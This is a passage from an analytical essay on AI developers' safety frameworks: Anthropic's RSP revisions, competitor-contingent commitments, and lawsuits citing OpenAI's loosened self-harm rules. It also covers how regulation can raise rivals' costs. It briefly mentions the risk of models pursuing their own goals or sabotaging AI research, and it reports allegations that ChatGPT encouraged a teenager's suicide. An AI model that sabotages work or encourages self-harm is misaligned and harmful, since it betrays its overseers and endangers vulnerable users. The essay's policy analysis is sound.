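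Anthropic also narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger safeguards for models that might help someone make a biological weapon. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and everyone a foreign state had compromised. It argued that the dangers in question didn't call for protection against these people. For instance, it thought a large number of users were more likely to get around a model's filters than to obtain a stolen copy. This may be correct, but the timing shows that a company can make a standard easier to meet just as it starts to apply.

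### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Under the old policy, Anthropic matched dangerous capabilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. It activated the level 3 safeguards (ASL-3) in May 2025. More capable models would need ASL-4 or ASL-5, which it had left largely undefined. Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would have to pause.

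Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic calls the latter "industry-wide recommendations" and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." For example, a security standard strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves used to be a future requirement for Anthropic and is now a recommendation for the industry.

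The company also dropped a requirement about AI that can do AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

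Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain or improve them. It also kept a senior employee responsible for the policy and a channel for staff to report violations anonymously. Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organization GovAI, emphasizes that the company did not lower any safeguard it already had.

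The main additions are two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for the coming months and years, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of sabotage. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and says they are not hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, estimates the overall danger from the company's models and explains why the benefits justify it. It must cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because competitors' models are already dangerous, it must explain the comparison and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

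Some of the new promises are very hard to break. Anthropic says it will keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in a Risk Report, or else report noteworthy changes. It can therefore drop a safeguard and still keep the promise by mentioning this in the next report. It also says it "should make a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk, but an outsider would find this difficult to test. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a model above the new research threshold and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk.

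Instead of removing its promise to pause, Anthropic could have kept it and chosen easily met definitions of ASL-4 and ASL-5, which it had never fully defined. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) says it considered this and decided that it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Removing the promise openly was better for readers, who could see that it was gone. A developer that cared more about its reputation might well have chosen easy definitions, and outsiders would have had trouble noticing.

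### Karnofsky's account of the old policy

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and led the rewrite, gave a personal account of why he wanted the change. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years their models would cross thresholds that required protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's products so severely that the effect would be similar.

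So if Anthropic's own staff found that a model had crossed one of those thresholds, the finding could do enormous damage to the company. This created the pressure Karnofsky described to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track to be good enough. He had felt that pressure himself, though he didn't think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

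Karnofsky had wanted the change for about a year, so he had a reason to emphasize the old policy's faults. But companies don't usually volunteer that their commercial interests put pressure on their safety assessments. This pressure is also easy to believe in because the tests are so uncertain. According to Anthropic, its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. When the evidence is ambiguous, a company will be tempted to choose the answer that doesn't require it to stop.

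Version 3.0 reduces that temptation by letting Anthropic report that a model is dangerous without having to pause. But such a report also has less effect. Whether this is a good trade depends on how likely Anthropic was to report the danger and then pause under the old rules.

The old policy did change what the company built. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something very much like the policy. Its researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous content. Engineers had to build these into the product at a tolerable cost, other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that sold access to the models had to run the same classifiers. A public goal with the leadership's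 support made it harder for busy departments to put this work off.

Karnofsky is less sure about the policy's effect on security. The policy led Anthropic to limit how quickly data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal the huge files that contain a model's weights. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from many smaller and duller improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. He isn't certain that even the filters were worth the effort.

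He concludes that public promises work best when the goal is difficult but achievable, as it was for the ASL-3 filters. Stopping the best state-backed thieves within two years was not achievable, and the goal left staff choosing between desperate long shots and ordinary incremental work rather than motivating them. If he is right, a company that replaces an impossible promise with a hard one may become safer, even though its framework looks weaker.

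Karnofsky also wrote that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known how people would react to later changes. He had thought of it as a first draft, but many readers treated it as a binding vow and saw any loosening as dishonorable. The *Fonda* court made the same argument about streetcar rules, except that the penalty there was a lawsuit instead of public disapproval. Karnofsky's account is some of the best direct evidence for the argument in this field because he helped write the promises, while a judge has to guess at a company's motives.

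But the prospect of public disapproval also gave the promise much of its value, because people would have little reason to believe a policy that Anthropic could loosen without objection. Karnofsky accepts that changes should meet some resistance and asks critics to judge each one on its merits, which is fair as long as they can see what changed and why. Stelling and colleagues point out that without change logs and justifications, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment. Anthropic publishes both, so its critics had plenty of information for judging its changes.

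### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone might have taken a job at Anthropic, or publicly defended it, because it had promised to stop if its models became too dangerous, and they can't go back and decide again now that the policy has changed.

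Anthropic's defense is that it always said it could revise the policy. An escape clause also let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to build an equally dangerous model without similar safeguards. A careful reader could have known from this that the pause was conditional, but the clause was in a footnote, while the description of the policy as a public commitment was easy to find. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A fair judgment is that Anthropic did not violate the policy by amending it, but did benefit from letting people think the promise was firmer than it was.

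Williams and Freund, who speak for themselves and not for GovAI, were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They thought the company could keep its promise to pause and fall behind its competitors, keep the promise but eventually use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, because a company that planned to use the escape clause would have an incentive to understate how much danger its models added.

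Williams and Freund still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have caused an uproar and perhaps brought in regulators. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic concludes that the danger is too high and then explains why it is going ahead. They also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

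Their practical suggestions are useful because they answer Anthropic's main argument. If the company can't promise safety results that depend on its competitors, it could still promise things it controls, such as a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for the goals in its roadmap, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level. Such promises would be easy to keep and to check. Checking matters because Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the field still has no standardized external audits.

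Williams and Freund also argue that if competition prevents any one company from being careful enough, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The company has since moved in that direction. In December 2025 it was asking for a federal transparency law with "flexible, lightweight requirements." Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments must play a larger role.

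### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has tied some of its safeguards to other developers' conduct since its first policy in 2023. OpenAI did the same in April 2025, when it added a clause to the Preparedness Framework allowing it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer.

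| Policy | What competitors do | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless developer is about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A developer reaches a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, while urging the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, under the conditions above |
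| Anthropic, 2026 | Nobody else is close to building a comparably powerful model | Must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Must match or exceed their overall level of safety, delaying if necessary |
| Anthropic, 2026 | One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

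OpenAI's conditions would probably prevent a sudden collapse in its standards, but they allow a large reduction. Suppose safeguards range from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a competitor releases an equally dangerous model at 2. OpenAI could go down to 3 and still be more protective than the competitor. The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet in this situation, because criminals can already use the other model and OpenAI can argue that weakening its own safeguards adds little danger. If several developers adopt clauses like this, the least careful one can end up setting the level for all of them without any agreement.

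Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could lead them all to weaken their standards. The reasoning has some merit, because a safeguard protects fewer people if attackers can avoid it by switching models. But a company that uses this reasoning should have to show that attackers would switch and that the other model is as useful to them.

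Anthropic's 2026 clauses mostly work the other way, requiring more of the company when its competitors do more. Williams and Freund describe this as a change in the starting point. Anthropic used to promise a high level of safeguards that it could lower if others didn't keep up. It now promises a lower level, which it says it will raise if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

The two clauses that could force a delay have conditions that are hard to meet. A single competitor with weak safeguards cancels the duty to match the others, and a single competitor close behind cancels the duty to wait. Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a clause applies.

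The duty to copy a better safeguard could matter sooner, because it applies once a single competitor has one. It offers some of the benefits of a customary standard without the wait for most of the industry to adopt a practice. Developers seem to have a lot to copy from each other. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best practices of all twelve developers would have scored 54%, compared with Anthropic's 34%. Those grades cover only written commitments, but they suggest that no developer leads on everything.

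### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8, 2026. Several of the changes gave outsiders or trustees more power. In April the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the right to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in the public version of a report. But the same revision guaranteed a fully unredacted copy to fewer employees, at least 200 people instead of all staff with regular clearance.

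The May revision is harder to score for a critic who simply counts "stronger" and "weaker" edits. Version 3.0 had a threshold for models that could significantly help a well-equipped group make new chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In the revised policy, the weapons only need to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19. But the model must now be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which appears to be a stricter requirement than significant help. The new wording is more precise, but whether it makes the threshold easier or harder to cross depends on the model.

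Anthropic had to revise the threshold for automated AI research twice. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers weren't sure whether this meant doubling the speed of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which is an easier target because twice as much work doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. In April Anthropic confirmed that it meant progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a normal year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years produce a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, so doubling the rate of progress means achieving that gain in one year.

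In July Anthropic decided that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they only kept progress from slowing, even if they made a dramatic difference. For example, if progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI, and AI tools kept it at ninefold, the overall pace would be no faster than before. Anthropic excluded such cases because it is looking for the start of runaway acceleration. A model could still cross the threshold by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost.

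In both clarifications, Anthropic chose the reading of the threshold that is harder to satisfy. That could be dilution, but Anthropic gives a plausible reason for each choice and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." A law that punished every unclear threshold would also be hard to apply, because Anthropic's staff wrote this one with care and still needed two further attempts to decide what it meant.

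### What caused the changes

The law clearly caused the companies to write compliance documents, since both say so. The evidence that legal risk caused Anthropic to drop the pause is much weaker. Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it could not meet the highest requirements alone. It did not mention lawsuits or penalties. Karnofsky's account is about competition and distorted risk assessments rather than legal risk.

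The timing supports them. Karnofsky began to push for the change in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. By the time version 3.0 appeared, Anthropic had already designated a different document as its framework under that law, so it had little need to weaken the voluntary policy to avoid the law's penalty for breaking a framework. Fear of negligence suits or of claims that the policy misled people could still have played some part. Nothing in the public record points to such a motive, but Anthropic's silence is only weak evidence against it, since a company would be unlikely to advertise it.

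Most of the other developers' revisions also came too early for SB 53's penalties to explain them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists the versions in force that November. OpenAI's dated from April, Meta's from July, xAI's from August and Google DeepMind's from September 22, a week before Newsom signed the bill. The companies may have expected a law like it, but they also had the same competitive reasons to revise as Anthropic.

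OpenAI's decision to separate its documents is the most suspicious case. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused it of violating SB 53 by not following the Preparedness Framework. Less than four months later, OpenAI designated a different document, with less specific requirements, as the one that counts under the law. If someone made a similar accusation now, OpenAI could answer that the Preparedness Framework is voluntary. But OpenAI also needed a public summary for European regulators, and Anthropic had made the same split without such a dispute. Drafts of the new document or advice from OpenAI's lawyers would be much better evidence of its motive than the timing.

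## Lawsuits that quote OpenAI's rules back at it

When a company loosens a published rule, the old version usually remains available, and a plaintiff's lawyer can compare the two. The parents of Adam Raine are making this comparison in their lawsuit against OpenAI. Adam, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. No court has decided whether that is true or whether OpenAI is liable.

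Most of the rules in dispute come from the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to respond to users. It covers everyday conversations rather than tests for catastrophic risks, so it isn't a safety framework. But OpenAI writes and publishes both kinds of document and can change them when it likes, so the case is a good preview of how a plaintiff might use an old framework.

### From a rushed launch to a removed rule

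The original complaint focused on the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the family alleged that Altman moved up the launch to compete with Google, and that doing so "made proper safety testing impossible."

That October, the family's law firm, Edelson PC, alleged in its *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI had weakened its rules on self-harm twice in the year before Adam died. Ostrovsky (2025) reported that the new allegation changed the firm's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

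The lawyers could have relied on the rules in force when Adam died, because the Model Spec still barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. But if ChatGPT broke that rule, OpenAI can say the model malfunctioned despite the company's efforts. The rewrite of the rule is much better evidence of a deliberate choice, because OpenAI's staff decided to make it.

| Version | What the text told ChatGPT to do | The family's reading |
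|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI replaced a clear refusal with an order to keep talking |
| February 2025 | "Take extra care in risky situations" and try to prevent imminent harm | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content |

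The family reads the 2022 version more broadly than it is worded. A teenager who tells a chatbot he is in despair isn't necessarily asking for content that promotes self-harm. The document also predates ChatGPT's launch by four months and includes the instruction "you should still take on a task," so OpenAI may have written it for people preparing training examples. The family will have to connect it to how ChatGPT behaved with the public.

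The 2024 version was also stricter in one way, because it instructed ChatGPT to point people toward help, while the 2022 passage suggested a flat refusal such as "I can't answer that." Elsewhere in the complaint, the lawyers write that the Model Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and provide crisis resources." Their objection to the instruction not to quit the conversation is stronger, because sometimes the safest thing is to end the conversation and send the person to someone trained to help.

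The lawyers cite a group of clinicians who recommended in September 2025 that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal thoughts by saying it isn't human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. That is more helpful than the 2022 refusal and firmer than the 2024 text. So a jury can't identify the safest version by counting refusals, and both sides will probably need experts.

### What the old rule can prove

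The family's best argument works even if the 2022 rule isn't the legal standard. If OpenAI once told its model to refuse self-harm content, it knew the content was dangerous and thought refusal was workable, so it can hardly argue that nobody foresaw the danger or that no precaution existed. Courts have let juries see police and railroad rules for the same reasons.

The lawyers support the feasibility argument by noting that ChatGPT still firmly refused some requests for copyrighted material. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. If so, OpenAI's systems could detect the danger as well as refuse requests.

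In a similar case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's suicide after he became dependent on a role-playing chatbot. According to Fathom, the court let her negligence claim proceed because she had alleged that the developers knew about the product's dangers. The ruling did not decide whether the company was negligent.

But a feasible precaution isn't always reasonable. Refusing to reproduce a song does the user very little harm, while refusing to talk to someone in crisis might leave that person with nobody to talk to. OpenAI could argue that it knew about the danger and changed the rule because it thought a supportive response would save more lives. The family alleges that OpenAI really changed it to keep people using the product. Internal messages from early 2024 would help settle this far more than the published texts.

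Intentional misconduct will be harder to prove. Dupré quotes the plaintiffs' side as expecting to show that OpenAI made decisions to weaken safety "with full knowledge that they would lead to innocent deaths." An abandoned rule shows that a company recognized a risk, but not that it knew people would die.

The family must also prove that the changes contributed to Adam's death. The lawyers allege that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, with ten times as many messages about self-harm. The increase fits their theory that the February revision drew him in, but it could also have happened because he was getting worse for other reasons.

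According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions, but 73.5% in longer conversations. If the model still passed the single-question test after OpenAI dropped its supposed refusal rule, the rewrite may have had less effect than the family thinks. The old rule might also have failed in long conversations. The family's lawyers respond that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange.

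In the complaint, the lawyers also cite OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. They allege that the company allowed too little time to test GPT-4o, even though the framework called for extensive evaluation of high-risk systems. The framework concerns catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't have covered how to handle Adam's conversations. The lawyers use it to support their claim that the company put its launch date ahead of its own procedures.

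### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* reports that OpenAI declined to discuss details of the amended complaint but said it continuously refines its systems to protect users. In court, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If a judge agrees, the families lose their strict product liability claims, under which a company can be liable for a defective design even if it took reasonable care. They could still sue for negligence, and OpenAI's old rules would matter at least as much in those claims.

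The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined *Raine* with eleven other suits for joint handling. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over. By August that judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

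Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by December 1 and that whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central dispute, but it gives no trial date. In April, a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit over two deaths, but only because the state cases would not resolve all its claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). None of these rulings settles whether loosening a rule is evidence of negligence, let alone of intentional misconduct.

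On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list the company's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research among the states' examples. The Raines' lawyers cite the same pledge and give the figure, 20%. A number makes a promise like this easy to quote in a lawsuit. Deleting the pledge now wouldn't remove that risk, because the states are suing over what OpenAI told the public at the time.

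### What OpenAI changed afterward

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It promised an update to strengthen those safeguards and make help easier to reach, according to Fortune (2025). Over the next few weeks it announced parental controls, and it later created an advisory council on well-being.

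The family's lawyers call these changes cosmetic. They object that parents have to find the controls and turn them on, and that none of the council's eight members specializes in suicide prevention. Their main objection is that OpenAI had not restored the refusal rule. In October 2025, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could safely relax most of the restrictions it had added.

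Later suits suggest that the dispute about ending conversations continues. One family in the San Francisco cases lost a 15-year-old son in April 2026, well after OpenAI announced its changes. The family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

The lawyers would probably have used a restored rule against OpenAI too, as proof that it could have kept the rule all along. But most courts don't treat a fix made after an injury as an admission of fault, so a company can usually tighten its rules safely afterward. That protection doesn't cover a rule it loosened before the injury.

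### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

The suits over the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, concern OpenAI's decision not to contact the police about a user. British Columbia sued in California in September. It alleges that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations but did not warn the police, and later failed to deliver promised reforms (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The province says "one telephone call to the RCMP," Canada's national police, could have prevented the shooting (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). Thirty witnesses had announced their own suits earlier that month, and the premier blamed OpenAI for those suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*,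 2026).

OpenAI has its own threshold for reporting a user to the police. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations crossed it, the plaintiffs can argue that the company broke its own rule. If they didn't, the plaintiffs can still argue that a reasonable company would have set a lower threshold, and OpenAI's compliance with its own rule would be a weak defense. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the conversations crossed it, partly because OpenAI has refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

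The plaintiffs also have to show that OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. In a Florida suit over a different shooting, OpenAI argues that it had no such duty and could not have known what the shooter planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If OpenAI had flagged the Tumbler Ridge conversations beforehand, it would have a harder time arguing that it could not have known about that shooter's plans. This gives companies another reason not to look for dangerous conversations.

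A company might also have good reason to raise its threshold for referring users to the police. If a developer reported every violent conversation, the police might receive thousands of reports about novelists and angry teenagers. Raising the threshold could help them find the dangerous users, but after the next attack, a lawyer could describe the change as a decision to stop warning the police.

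### The price of having had a rule

In this invented example, firms G and H run identical chatbots that each cause $20 million in harm. G never had a strict refusal rule, while H had one for two years and dropped it. A jury has a 20% chance of finding G negligent and a 70% chance of finding H negligent, because the old rule helps prove that H knew about the danger and could have prevented it. G's expected liability is therefore $4 million and H's is $14 million. Having once had the rule adds $10 million to H's expected liability, even though its users are no worse off than G's today and may have been safer during those two years.

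That $10 million can do some good. If H's rule works well but dropping it would bring in a net $6 million of business, H will keep the rule because it stands to lose more than it would gain. This gives a company a reason to hesitate before trading safety for engagement. The Raines accuse OpenAI of making that trade without hesitating.

But H may also foresee the problem before it writes the rule. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the rule will work and earn it $5 million in trust, and a 40% chance that the rule will backfire and cost $9 million if H keeps it. If H can drop a bad rule for free, writing the rule is worth $3 million on average. If dropping it costs $10 million in extra liability, H will keep even a bad rule, because keeping it costs $1 million less. The rule then loses $0.6 million on average ($3 million minus $3.6 million), so H never writes it. Holden Karnofsky's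 regret that Anthropic's first policy was so ambitious is evidence that people who write such rules think this way, although he was reacting to public criticism, not lawsuits.

A court could reduce the problem by looking closely at why the company changed the rule. If H recorded evidence that the rule was backfiring and replaced it with something better, its chance of losing might fall from 70% to 30%. Its history would then cost only $2 million. H would drop the rule if it backfired, and writing it would be worth $2.2 million on average. A company that dropped a working rule to increase engagement would still face the full $10 million. This works only if juries can tell the two cases apart and companies don't invent safety reasons for commercial decisions. Records made before the change, such as test results and objections from staff, deserve much more weight than an explanation written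 after a lawsuit.

Courts could also reduce the advantage of never having had a rule. H's old rule was public, so someone suing G could cite it to show that the danger was known and that at least one company had found a precaution workable. If that raised G's chance of losing to 50%, G's expected liability would be $10 million, and H would be only $4 million worse off than G because of its history. The Raines' argument is least likely to discourage strict rules if plaintiffs can also use it against companies that never wrote one.

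## Whether leading AI firms shape safety standards to burden rivals

If a plaintiff can cite one company's safety rule against a competitor that never adopted it, the rule can raise the competitor's costs. A company that wanted to raise competitors' costs could do so more reliably by persuading a legislature to require the rule, and a White House official accused Anthropic of doing roughly that. The state laws passed so far put little burden on start-ups. Rules that cover open-weight models, or shared limits on AI progress, could favor some developers much more than those laws do.

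### How a costly rule can be profitable

Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, in which a large company cuts its prices to drive smaller ones out. That loses money at first and pays off only later, if at all. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if every rival survives, because rivals with higher costs sell less and the large company can charge more. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may be "virtually costless to the predator."

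Even if a rule costs rivals more than it costs the leader, the leader profits only if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its average cost does.

In this invented example, a leading developer sells 60 million subscriptions a year and its smaller rivals sell 40 million at the same price. A new safety rule adds $2 to the leader's cost per subscription and $10 to the rivals'. For every $1 their margin falls, the rivals offer 2 million fewer subscriptions, and for every $1 the price rises, buyers want 2 million fewer. At the old price, the rivals would therefore cut 20 million subscriptions. A $5 price increase eliminates this shortage because the rivals restore 10 million subscriptions and buyers give up the other 10 million.

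The leader still sells 60 million subscriptions. It collects $5 more and spends $2 more on each, so it gains $180 million a year. If the rule had cost the leader $6 per subscription, it would have lost $60 million a year, even though the rule cost its rivals $10 per subscription. In this example, the price rises by only half of the rivals' extra cost. It would rise by a larger share if buyers had fewer alternatives.

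Salop and Scheffman ask whether such a strategy profits the dominant firm, injures competitors, and leaves consumers worse off. A safety rule also affects people outside the market. In the example, buyers and rivals together lose $650 million, so the net cost after the leader's gain is $470 million. The rule would still be worth having if it prevented $1 billion in harm to people outside the market. So a leader's profit from a rule is a reason to check the rule's benefits, but doesn't show that the rule is bad.

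The type of cost matters too. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* points out that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which rise with every sale. If the rule instead required every developer to run the same $50 million testing program, an extra subscription would cost rivals no more than before. They would have no reason to sell fewer, so the price would not change. The leader would also have to spend the $50 million, and could profit only if the expense made some rivals quit or kept new ones from starting.

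### What happened to American factories

In *Predation through Regulation* (1985; published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 1987), Bartel and Thomas looked for this effect in workplace safety and pollution rules for American manufacturing from 1974 to 1978. They roughly measured the cost of the safety rules to each industry by its fines, and the cost of the environmental rules by its spending on pollution control. They then tested whether regulation hurt wages and profits less in industries with larger workplaces, more union members, or more jobs in the North and Midwest.

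Workplace size, unionization and region each affected how regulation related to wages. Regulation was associated with lower wages in industries with small, nonunion workplaces in the South and West, and with higher wages in industries with large, unionized workplaces elsewhere. Unionization mattered most for profits. Regulation's estimated effect on profits was more favorable in the most unionized industries than in the least unionized, by 12.8% of the average return on assets.

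The result for size, the most relevant to AI, was weak. Profits fell less at larger workplaces, but this advantage faded above about 200 workers. With unionization and region held at their averages, the estimated effect on profits was negative at every size Bartel and Thomas report. They suggest that workers may have captured most of the gains, or that their profit data were poor.

Bartel and Thomas concluded that large, unionized Northern firms were "clearly gaining wealth" at the expense of small, nonunion Southern ones. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because it consists of industry averages, which can't show one company gaining from another's loss. It also doesn't show that the winners had lobbied for the rules. Bartel and Thomas didn't test whether the rules were worth their cost, and they admit that this leaves their case for calling the rules predatory incomplete.

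Their explanation of how regulation can favor some firms is still useful. Compliance often costs small firms more per unit of output, and an earlier study they cite found that small mines closed after a 1969 coal safety law. Regulators can also treat firms differently, as when inspectors targeted small workplaces more intensively in the mid-1970s and pollution rules were stricter for new plants than for old ones. An AI law that was stricter for newcomers than for established developers would deserve the same suspicion.

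### Who the state laws cover

In September 2025 Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53, writing that it "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow." New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. A leading company that already meets such rules would support them whether it wanted to burden its rivals or thought the practices were necessary. Anthropic's stated reason was that competition could otherwise push developers to cut back their safety programs. That reason is partly commercial, since a law binds competitors too, but the public also benefits if the safeguards work.

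SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, so they don't reach start-ups. Developers publish very little about what their safeguards cost, so it is hard to say how much difference the revenue threshold makes. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes a sample disclosure that assigns an illustrative 4% of a company's computing power to classifiers that screen for misuse. The cost of running such classifiers grows with use, so it might take a similar share of a large and a small developer's budget.

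Testing is different because a dangerous model needs roughly the same tests however many customers it has. If a testing program cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.05% of the revenue of a developer earning $20 billion, 2% at $500 million, and half at $20 million. The exemption covers the last case, where the rule would harm competition most.

SB 53's other threshold, 10^26 training operations, may help some leading firms that train efficiently, an effect few people expected. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. This suggests that a less efficient competitor could cross the threshold with a weaker model while a stronger Claude model stayed below it. Anthropic presumably wasn't counting on this in 2025, since its endorsement of the bill warned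 that the threshold might miss some powerful models.

### The charge against Anthropic

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or part of it, gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's "AI czar," accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had described AI as "a real and mysterious creature," according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

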